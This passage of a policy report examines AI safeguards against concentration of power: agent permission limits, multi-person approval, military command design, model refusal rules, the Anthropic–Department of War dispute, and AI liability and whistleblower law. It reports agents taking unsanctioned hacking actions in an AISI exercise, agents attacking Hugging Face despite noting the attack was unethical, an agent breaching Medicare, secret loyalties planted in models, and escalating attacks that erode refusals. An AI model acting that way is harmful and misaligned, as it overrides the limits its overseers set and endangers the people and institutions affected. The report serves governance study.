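Keeping records to guard against concentrated power can help expose a corrupt minister, but it can also give the state a new way to watch everyone else, including its opponents. If the law required every AI agent to log who it worked for and what it did, the government could search the logs for people who had asked an agent to book a bus to a protest, contact a journalist or find an abortion clinic. Signatures would make this worse because people could no longer plausibly deny making a request.

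One way to reduce this danger is to trace actions more closely the more power they involve. An official who uses AI to spend public money or command police robots has a much weaker claim to privacy about those actions than a citizen who uses it to plan a holiday. A private user's agent could carry an identifier that doesn't reveal the user's name, and a separate organisation could hold the link between the two and disclose it only under a court order. Deleting records early would also help, but the Medicare case shows the risk of deleting them too early, because OpenAI found the breach in records that were almost two months old.

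Bucci and Lu's distinction between advice and action suggests another boundary for delegation records. In their terms, a system that only gives advice exercises no authority, so the records would not need to cover ordinary conversations with a chatbot. This would protect much private thought and speech, but there would also be no delegation record of a conversation in which someone learned how to make a poison.

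## Limits on high-impact actions

A limit on high-impact actions can stop an AI system from emptying a ministry's bank account. Records may help investigators find out who gave the order, but by then the money may be gone. People can put limits in the software around the system, in the rules about who may give it orders, or in its training.

### Limits on an agent's permissions

Software can restrict what an AI agent does even if the agent would prefer to do something else. Four kinds of restriction are common:

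- Narrow access gives the agent only the accounts, files and websites that its task requires.
- A spending cap limits how much money it can pay out.
- A rate limit restricts how many actions it can take in an hour.
- A delay holds back an irreversible step for long enough that a person can cancel it.

A cap on each payment and a rate limit together put a ceiling on losses:

maximum loss = largest payment × payments per hour × hours until someone notices

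Suppose a shop lets an agent make up to 30 refunds an hour, each of no more than $200. If the agent malfunctions and staff take four hours to notice, the shop can lose at most $24,000. Without the hourly limit, an agent that could make one $200 refund every second could give away $2.88 million in that time.

This arithmetic doesn't help when a single action can cause a disaster. Shu and Wei would bar AI systems from deciding to use force, shut down critical infrastructure or release code that spreads by itself, among other decisions. An organisation needs to delay such actions, require a person's approval or ban them outright. A delay works only if somebody is watching and the agent can't shorten it. If an agent asks to delete a hospital's backups at midnight on a Friday, a 24-hour delay may expire before anyone returns to work.

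An agent might also get round its limits by creating other agents. Stefano Valente, in the comments on his essay *The Interposition Problem* on Futurium, a European Commission forum, proposes that a person should approve each new agent individually. That would be slow for agents that routinely split a task among dozens of helpers. It may be enough to have all the helpers share the first agent's budget and access, and to require approval only when an agent asks for more.

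In its July 2026 hacking exercise, the UK's AISI relied partly on a much weaker kind of limit, a written instruction. The agents had internet access, and hacking filters were off. They took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, which is a poor record for a limit on hacking, even though the other 92 per cent of runs stayed within bounds.

If AISI had allowed connections only to a list of approved addresses, the agents could not have directly attacked anything else. But the list would probably have included GitHub, where one agent left material during the exercise. General-purpose websites are hard to make safe this way, because an agent can use the same site to download a tool and to contact a stranger.

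Permission limits work best against accidents and misaligned agents. They do little against a leader who controls the software, because he can raise the spending cap or remove the delay. To restrain him, other people must have a say in what the system does.

### Approval by several people

Suppose a head of state wants to give an illegitimate order, and two officials must approve it before any AI system will carry it out. Each official would consent to such an abuse with a probability of 5 per cent. If they decide independently, the probability that both consent is:

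0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent

The second official reduces the chance of abuse from one in 20 to one in 400. Without the assumption of independence, the formula is:

chance that both consent = chance that the first consents × chance that the second consents if the first does

If the head of state appoints both officials, the chance that the second consents when the first does may be much higher than 5 per cent. They may belong to the same party, believe the same false story about an emergency, or fear the same punishment. If the second official consents half the time when the first does, 2.5 per cent of abuses get through. If the second always follows the first, 5 per cent get through, the same as with only one approval.

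The head of state may also choose people who are likely to consent. If each of the two appointees has a 90 per cent chance of consenting, the chance that both consent is 81 per cent, even if they decide independently.

The power to dismiss officials has a similar effect. If each new candidate has a 5 per cent chance of consenting, a leader who can keep replacing those who refuse has a better than even chance of finding a willing official for one post within 14 candidates. President Nixon found an official willing to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor on his third try. Two-person approval is therefore much stronger if different institutions choose the approvers and the leader can't remove them. A record of each refusal would also help by alerting others to what the leader had tried to do.

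Adding approvers also blocks more legitimate orders. The table assumes that each approver approves 5 per cent of abusive orders, rejects 5 per cent of legitimate ones, and decides independently.

| Rule | Abusive orders approved | Legitimate orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two approvers | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| All three approvers | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three approvers | 0.7% | 0.7% |

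Requiring approval from any two of three people provides more protection and causes less obstruction than relying on a single approver. But if the leader appoints two of the three, those two can approve his actions without the third.

### Limits on military command

Forethought suggests two ways to stop one person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup. An army could keep its existing chain of command and put each small group of autonomous weapons under a different junior officer. A general who wanted to use them all would still need many officers to cooperate. Alternatively, the weapons could operate as one large force that follows an order only after several people approve it. A major change of objective could require more approvals than a minor one, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

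Keeping the junior officers preserves more of the old check on power, since each can refuse. But it gives up some of the speed and coordination that make autonomous weapons attractive, so an army at war might be tempted to remove the officers. Group approval would be faster, but it depends on a few people whom a leader might be able to appoint.

Neither arrangement would stop weapons that were secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. Forethought therefore wants armies to buy from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could subvert enough of the force. The suppliers would also have to use different developers' AI to design and operate the weapons, because five manufacturers that relied on one company's model could all pass on the same hidden loyalty.

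Even a small disloyal force could succeed if every other system stayed out of the fight. A more speculative proposal from Forethought would bar autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens but let them fight foreign invaders and other AI systems at home. Loyal robots could then resist disloyal ones, while human soldiers dealt with any human rebels. A president would have no robots that could shoot protesters. However, a robot might struggle to tell a disloyal machine from a loyal one if both claimed to be defending the constitution.

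Forethought also recommends an off-switch that people can operate remotely and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. Whoever holds the switch could help a coup succeed by disabling weapons that would otherwise be used to stop it. Giving different people switches for separate parts of the army would reduce that danger.

Limits on weapons already in service may come too late if someone can build new ones. Forethought therefore wants oversight to depend on what a factory could make, regardless of its stated purpose. A factory that makes delivery drones might need close supervision if it could quickly and secretly switch to armed ones.

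### Rules that the model follows

Developers can also train a model to refuse some orders from anyone. Such rules could apply in situations that no list of permissions anticipated.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the rules they want their models to follow. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution absolutely forbids its Claude models to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, even if Anthropic makes the request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

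The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a list of prohibited uses and on the law. It prohibits using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance, undermining human autonomy or eroding civic participation, and it requires the models to comply with applicable laws. It has no comparable set of questions for judging whether someone's power is legitimate.

The difference would matter if a government asked for help drafting a law to postpone an election indefinitely. Drafting a bill is usually legal. The response would depend on whether the government was escaping accountability under Anthropic's text, and on whether the bill eroded participation in civic life under OpenAI's. A model could reasonably refuse under either, but Anthropic's text explains more fully how to decide and leaves more to Claude's judgement.

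A developer's published rules may not apply to all of its models. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its main, generally available models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The riskiest uses of AI, such as military ones, may involve these specialised models.

Some legal scholars would make obedience to the law the central rule. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, especially when the agents work for the government. For example, a government AI agent would refuse to wiretap a judge without a warrant, as a conscientious police officer should. They also propose that the law give AI agents duties, which would not require giving them rights.

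A rule based on law is more predictable than one based on legitimacy, and people can change it through a legislature. But Forethought points out that some steps towards a coup, including planting a secret loyalty in a model, may not be illegal, so developers would have to prohibit them separately. It is also unclear how a model should interpret the law when people make contradictory claims about it.

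### Tests of whether models refuse

Researchers seem to have published few tests that directly ask models to help with a coup. The closest evidence comes from tests of other harmful or dishonest requests. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues compared how people and language models responded to instructions to cheat, for example when reporting the result of a die roll. The models were more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The result is worrying if AI systems replace officials who might refuse to help with a coup, although cheating at dice is much less serious than overthrowing a government.

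Lowet and Kurzeja trained small add-on modules on material based on Anthropic's constitution and also tested them against attacks that escalate over a conversation. Safety instructions at the start of the conversation gave little protection, but the best modules made the main model about 30 percentage points more likely to resist. A plotter might well escalate this way, since a request to list a country's generals sounds much less alarming than a request to plan their arrest. However, the harmful requests came from general collections and the models were small, so the experiment does not show how a leading model would respond to a plotter.

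Forethought warns that a model may not recognise a coup from any single conversation. Some steps towards a coup, such as lobbying, are legal, and defending a computer system can look much like preparing to attack it. Forethought therefore recommends that developers review patterns of use across many conversations as well as individual requests. Reviewing these patterns helps when a plotter needs hundreds of answers, but not when a single order to an armed robot is enough.

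An AI agent may recognise that an action is wrong and still take it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical but joined in anyway.

A developer can also remove a model's refusals by retraining it, and some staff already do research with versions that lack safeguards. Forethought suggests that developers require several people's permission for access to these versions, or avoid making them. Neither would be simple, because staff retrain models often and any retraining could weaken the models' refusals.

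### Anthropic and the Department of War

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether an AI developer can limit how a government uses its models. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the department allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used its model.

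In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it remove Claude from its systems if it wanted another supplier.

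The government held that officials, acting within the law, should decide how the military uses its tools. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The department also worried that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

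Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that otherwise the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the department designated the company a risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

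| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Outcome | Mostly for Anthropic | For the government, by two votes to one |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government unlawfully punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

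The courts also drew different conclusions about Claude's reliability. The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The California court described what was apparently the same incident. It said the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem. Steptoe reports that the appeals court also cited Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would break its terms of use. Amodei, however, had said publicly that Anthropic never objected to particular military operations.

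By the time of the California ruling, the government had conceded that Anthropic could not access Claude once the department had deployed it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court still considered the software open to manipulation because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. This reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since every developer trains its own models.

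The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a prediction.

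The dispute shows that one developer's limits may do little to restrain a government. In 2025, Forethought recommended that contracts let AI companies veto particularly dangerous uses. Anthropic's contract included something similar, and the department responded by trying to remove the company from its supply chain. If other suppliers accept all lawful uses, the government can still do what Anthropic refused to help with.

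A designation may also discourage other companies from setting limits. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument in a court filing, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. At the appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said the department could have declined to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would have left the department free to choose its tools without penalising a company for its terms. It would not have prevented either of the disputed uses, because only a law or an agreement among all the leading suppliers could do that.

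### Who decides what is legitimate

The two rulings also show why it is hard to tell a model to follow the law. On 26 September, a model asked whether the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech would have found that one federal court had said yes and a higher one, in a different part of the country, had said no. The government had admitted procedural errors in the California case but still defended its actions in court. It is unreasonable to expect a model to know the answer when judges disagree.

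A model could wait for the courts to settle a dispute. This works for contract disputes, but it can favour whoever already holds power. If a president loses an election and orders AI systems to keep him in office while he appeals, systems that preserve the status quo will help him.

A better rule might be for a model to refuse any action that would stop others from settling the dispute. It could help the president's lawyers write an appeal but not help him arrest the judges, block the count or shut down newspapers. The model would not have to decide who had won the election, but it would still need reliable information about what was happening, and a president who controlled its sources might be able to falsify that information.

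Courts can also lose their independence. A leader who has filled them with supporters may obtain a ruling that he can stay in office for life, and a model that only followed the law would then help him. Anthropic's questions about process and accountability are meant for such cases. But a model that can reject a supreme court's ruling as illegitimate might also reject a sound one, perhaps because someone has persuaded it that the judges are corrupt. It is probably safer for a model to follow the courts by default in routine government work and to use broader judgement only for extreme acts such as ending elections.

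### Whether refusal gives AI or its developer too much power

Being able to refuse gives an AI system less power than being able to act. If a model refuses to write a surveillance programme, officials can write it themselves or buy another model. But if AI systems do nearly all of a government's work, their refusal becomes a veto, and the people who trained them decide what the government can do.

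Copies of a model may also all refuse or all comply. Suppose a plot requires 100 officials, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 99.4 per cent. If 100 copies of one model replace them and all respond in the same way, that chance falls to 5 per cent, although a refusal by all 100 would stop the work. A bad rule in a model would therefore do more damage than a bad decision by one official, and a government that used several developers' models would be less exposed to a bad rule in any one of them.

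The department's fear that a supplier could change its model during a conflict is reasonable, whether or not Anthropic would do so. A government could address it by testing a fixed version and requiring joint approval for updates. It would also help to publish the rules for what the model should refuse, so that the government and the public know them in advance. These measures would not remove a secret loyalty, which evaluators would have to find separately.

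People disagree about whether a model should do more than refuse. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This could expose a plot early, but a model might report an innocent person or be misled by a forged order. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to become enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing, and Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. An alert that goes to several officials who must check it before acting would give the model less power than one that triggers an automatic response.

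### Approval fatigue and the cost of delay

One objection to human approval is that people stop paying attention. A supervisor who reviews 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. In his essay for Futurium, Valente argues that requiring approval for everything can produce very little real oversight, because people start to approve requests automatically. He also describes a subtler failure, in which the AI makes refusing seem impractical and so in effect makes the decision itself, even though a person formally approves it.

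Valente proposes sorting actions by how reversible they are, how much is at stake, how personal they are, and whether there is time for a real review. An agent could sort emails without asking, but should never sign a binding contract by itself. The supervisor would have 24 minutes for each request if she had to approve only the 20 most serious of the 1,000. An organisation could look for rubber-stamping by checking whether people approve requests within seconds or never refuse any. Valente presents no trials of his scheme, and a system that sorts actions wrongly could let a dangerous one through without anyone seeing it.

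The other objection is that delay can lose money or lead to deaths. A company whose agents wait for approval may lose customers to one whose agents don't. Shu and Wei treat human review and delay as costs that competing organisations try to reduce, so even sensible limits tend to erode. A company can't easily resist this pressure alone. A law that imposed the same limits on its domestic competitors would remove much of the disadvantage, but the company would still be at a disadvantage to rivals in other countries.

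AI systems don't need the same freedom for every urgent action. In a war, waiting an hour for approval could mean losing a city, so an army could approve in advance a system that only shoots down incoming missiles, while still requiring several people to approve an attack on another country. A hospital could let an agent raise an alarm immediately but not change a patient's treatment.

Some emergencies can't be anticipated, so most systems need a way to override their limits. A leader planning a coup could declare a false emergency to use the override. An override is safer if it covers only specified actions, expires within hours and can be renewed only with the consent of a body the leader doesn't control.

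## Legal accountability

A president who declares a false emergency to override the limits on an AI system may be breaking the law, and so may a company that lies about how dangerous its model is. Whether the law would stop either one depends on who can enforce it and whether they can enforce it in time. Four legal tools are relevant.

| Legal tool | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What it can change before a catastrophe |
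|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before harm | Mainly AI developers | Regulators and attorneys general | It can force a company to test a model, report dangers or withdraw it |
| Liability after harm | Developers and operators | Injured people, through the courts | It gives companies a reason to be careful, if they expect to pay |
| Criminal and constitutional limits | Presidents, ministers and soldiers | Prosecutors, courts and legislatures | Courts can block an order, and legislatures can remove the person who gave it |
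| Whistleblower protection | Employers | Employees who sue, and attorneys general | It helps warnings reach people who can act on them |

### Duties before harm

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers over general-purpose models. It presumes a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

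Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such a model itself or through independent experts. It can also require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, a power that evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI don't have. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

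California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

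Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if they cause injury, death or enormous damage. OpenAI's agent injured nobody when it broke into Australia's Medicare website, so the developer would probably not have to report a similar breach in California.

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the changes, which included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and keeping the assessments of internal use confidential.

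Two more state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles SB 53, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act also lets the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, which could help the law keep up with the technology. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, and that legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits.

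Illinois kept that requirement in SB 315. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft says that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. However, because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety plan, a developer that promises little could pass easily.

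California has chosen to regulate AI auditors first. The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. A companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars anyone who isn't on it from auditing compliance with state law. Both laws could make audits more trustworthy, but neither makes a developer safer until someone commissions an audit.

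### Why liability alone is weak

A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. This reason becomes much weaker when the harm would cost more than everything the company owns is worth.

Suppose a firm with assets of $50 billion has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Then:

expected harm = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

firm's expected liability = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million at most

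A $200 million precaution that removed the danger would save the public $1 billion. It would save the firm at most $50 million, because a court can't collect more than the firm has, so the firm would lose money by taking it. Economists call a firm in this position judgment-proof.

The incentive may be even weaker. If victims could prove in only half of cases that the firm was responsible, its expected liability would fall to $25 million. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Gradual disempowerment might never give anyone a claim, because no single company would have caused it and each step might be legal.

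Firms have reasons besides liability to be careful. Their customers might leave after a minor accident, and their owners could die in a major one. Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, such as injuries from a chatbot's bad medical advice, but it is least reliable for the catastrophes most relevant to this report.

Some lawmakers have proposed reducing this liability for developers who take safety measures. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early version of the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by models that a private organisation had certified. Under the final law, courts must instead treat an audit as relevant to a case but not conclusive. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers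 from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

Such an exchange can benefit the public. In the example, it would do so if the firm took the $200 million precaution in return for relief from $50 million of expected liability. Publishing a protocol is a much smaller concession, since the firm could do it without taking the precaution. Private certification would also be risky if developers could choose the least demanding certifier.

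### Insurance, earlier penalties and personal liability

One remedy is to require developers to buy insurance. For example, a firm with $50 billion in assets might be able to eliminate a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe by spending $200 million on a precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm's assets and insurance together covered at least $200 billion of harm, so the firm would need $150 billion of insurance. A fair premium would be $150 million, which an insurer would stop charging if it could verify the precaution. The firm would also save its own expected liability of $50 million, so its total savings would equal the cost of the precaution.

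Insurers would find it hard to sell such a policy. Natural disasters cost insurers worldwide about $140 billion in 2024, and a single AI accident could cost them more. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is. If the true chance were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the fair premium would be ten times higher, at $1.5 billion.

American law requires nuclear operators to insure their plants and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps operators' liability at roughly that amount. A smaller policy for AI developers could still be useful if insurers inspected the companies and charged careless ones more. But it would do little about an executive who planned a coup, because insurers rarely cover deliberate wrongdoing.

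Another remedy, proposed by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, is to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could have been a catastrophe. In the example, the firm needs another $150 million of incentive to take the precaution. Suppose skipping it also creates a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $10 million of damage. Punitive damages of $15 billion for that accident would supply the missing incentive, and the firm could afford to pay them.

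Current American law would not allow punitive damages close to this size. The Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so the firm would probably pay less than $100 million, and expected punitive damages would be under $1 million. Weil's proposal would therefore need new legislation. It would also fail if no smaller accident happened before a catastrophe.

Regulators could instead penalise the firm for skipping the precaution, even if nothing went wrong. This would work if:

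penalty × chance of detection ≥ $150 million

The table compares this requirement with the maximum penalties in several laws and a federal draft from June 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives the New York figures, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives those for the federal draft. The comparison assumes that each law required the precaution and that the firm had annual revenue of $20 billion.

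| Law or draft | Maximum penalty | What it would take to make the precaution pay |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | At least 150 violations, all detected |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | At least 51 violations, all detected |
| Federal draft | $1 million per violation per day | One violation lasting 150 days, if detection is certain |
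| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, or $600 million | A 25% chance of detection |

On these figures, only the EU fine is large enough for a single penalty to deter the firm. The state penalties can punish a company for withholding a report, but are too small to change an expensive decision about safety. Even the EU fine would deter the firm only if a regulator could show that the Act required this precaution, which would be hard if experts disagreed about the danger.

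Making executives personally liable might be a cheaper way to change decisions, but financial penalties alone would not be enough. A chief executive with $100 million and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing it all has an expected loss of $100,000, far less than he might earn by releasing a model early. Prison is a stronger threat, especially when it punishes an offence committed well before any disaster. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, an American executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to ten years.

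A similar rule could require AI executives to certify that they have disclosed every major internal use of their models. Prosecutors would then only need to prove that an executive lied, not that the lie caused a catastrophe. The rule might encourage executives to avoid learning about problems, so it would have to require them to look for problems. It would not deter an executive who expected to control the prosecutors.

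### Limits on officials

A president who uses AI to seize power is more likely to break criminal or constitutional law than a rule about model safety. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and prosecutors can charge people who conspire to overthrow the government by force. Courts can block an order before anyone carries it out. But judges may disagree about what is lawful, as they did over the government's treatment of Anthropic.

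Criminal law restrains an American president less than it restrains other officials. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who organised a military coup to stay in power would be immune. The majority dismissed such warnings as fearmongering about extreme hypotheticals. Until a court decides such a case, a president planning a coup could reasonably hope to be immune.

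A president can also pardon people who commit federal crimes for him. Congress can remove a president by impeachment without proving a crime in court, but this takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never convicted a president.

Automation weakens these limits further, because courts can imprison a soldier who obeys an unlawful order but not a robot that does the same. Legislators could hold the officer who deploys an autonomous weapon legally responsible for what it does, and make it a crime to plant a secret loyalty in government AI. Prosecutors could enforce the second law before a coup began, if someone had discovered the loyalty.

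### Whistleblower protection

Employees may discover a hidden loyalty or a false safety report long before outsiders do. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the Act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

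Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously and must brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This could help an employee who suspects the chief executive of planning a coup, though she would still have to trust the other directors.

California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly briefings, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes similar provisions in Illinois as an advance on California's. The two laws differ more clearly in who can go to court. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois law leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives private individuals no right to sue. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

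California's protection also has gaps. It covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, SB 53, so it may not protect METR's evaluators, who work inside Anthropic but are not its employees. The EU's broader protections for people who report violations of the AI Act extend to contractors and can cover someone who goes to the press after the authorities fail to act.

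Whistleblower protection is likely to be most effective in the next few years, because automation would later leave fewer employees to notice and report a plot.

### The White House accord and federal law

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI safety at the start of December 2026. It had a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

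Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor without breaking its promise.

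The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders covers training, so it could apply to dangerous models before their release. But the companies' promises are not legally binding, and the accord gives no one new power to punish a company that ignores it. According to its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord also doesn't limit what the president may do with AI.

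Another voluntary arrangement may increase the government's advantage. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI regulation urged Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models that supports his executive order of 2 June. They objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. Early access could help officials repair dangerous weaknesses, but if the rules are secret, the public can't tell whether officials are using it only for that.

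The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against companies that deceive their customers, and it might treat a broken public promise about safety as deception. It can also compel companies to hand over documents. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law. Consumer protection law is also poorly suited to dealing with a company that is honest about a dangerous product.

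Congress is considering broader duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says the bill would move the rules in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Trahan has since been revising the bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models. It might therefore cover internal deployment that could pass a secret loyalty from one model to the next. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI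 Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any legislation as uncertain.

### Whether these laws cover concentration of power

The laws cover internal deployment better than they cover abuse of power by a government.

| Instrument | Internal deployment | Government use | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly, since its main duties apply to models a company puts on the market | Covers many civilian uses but not military or national security ones | Not by name, though systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole |
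| California SB 53 | Yes, through safety plans and confidential summaries | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Modelled closely on California's law | Same exclusion | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, and auditors check the safety plan from 2028 | Same exclusion | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Only if someone commissions an audit | No limits on officials | No |
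| White House accord | Yes, but voluntarily | No limits on officials | No |

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) confirms that safety plans in Illinois must address internal use. But the state laws' definitions of catastrophe leave out most coups.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also commit a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, evade the control of its developer or user, or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Army robots that surrounded a legislature on a president's orders would do none of these, because he would control them throughout. Robots secretly loyal to someone else would evade the army's control, so they might meet the definition, but only if they did enough harm.

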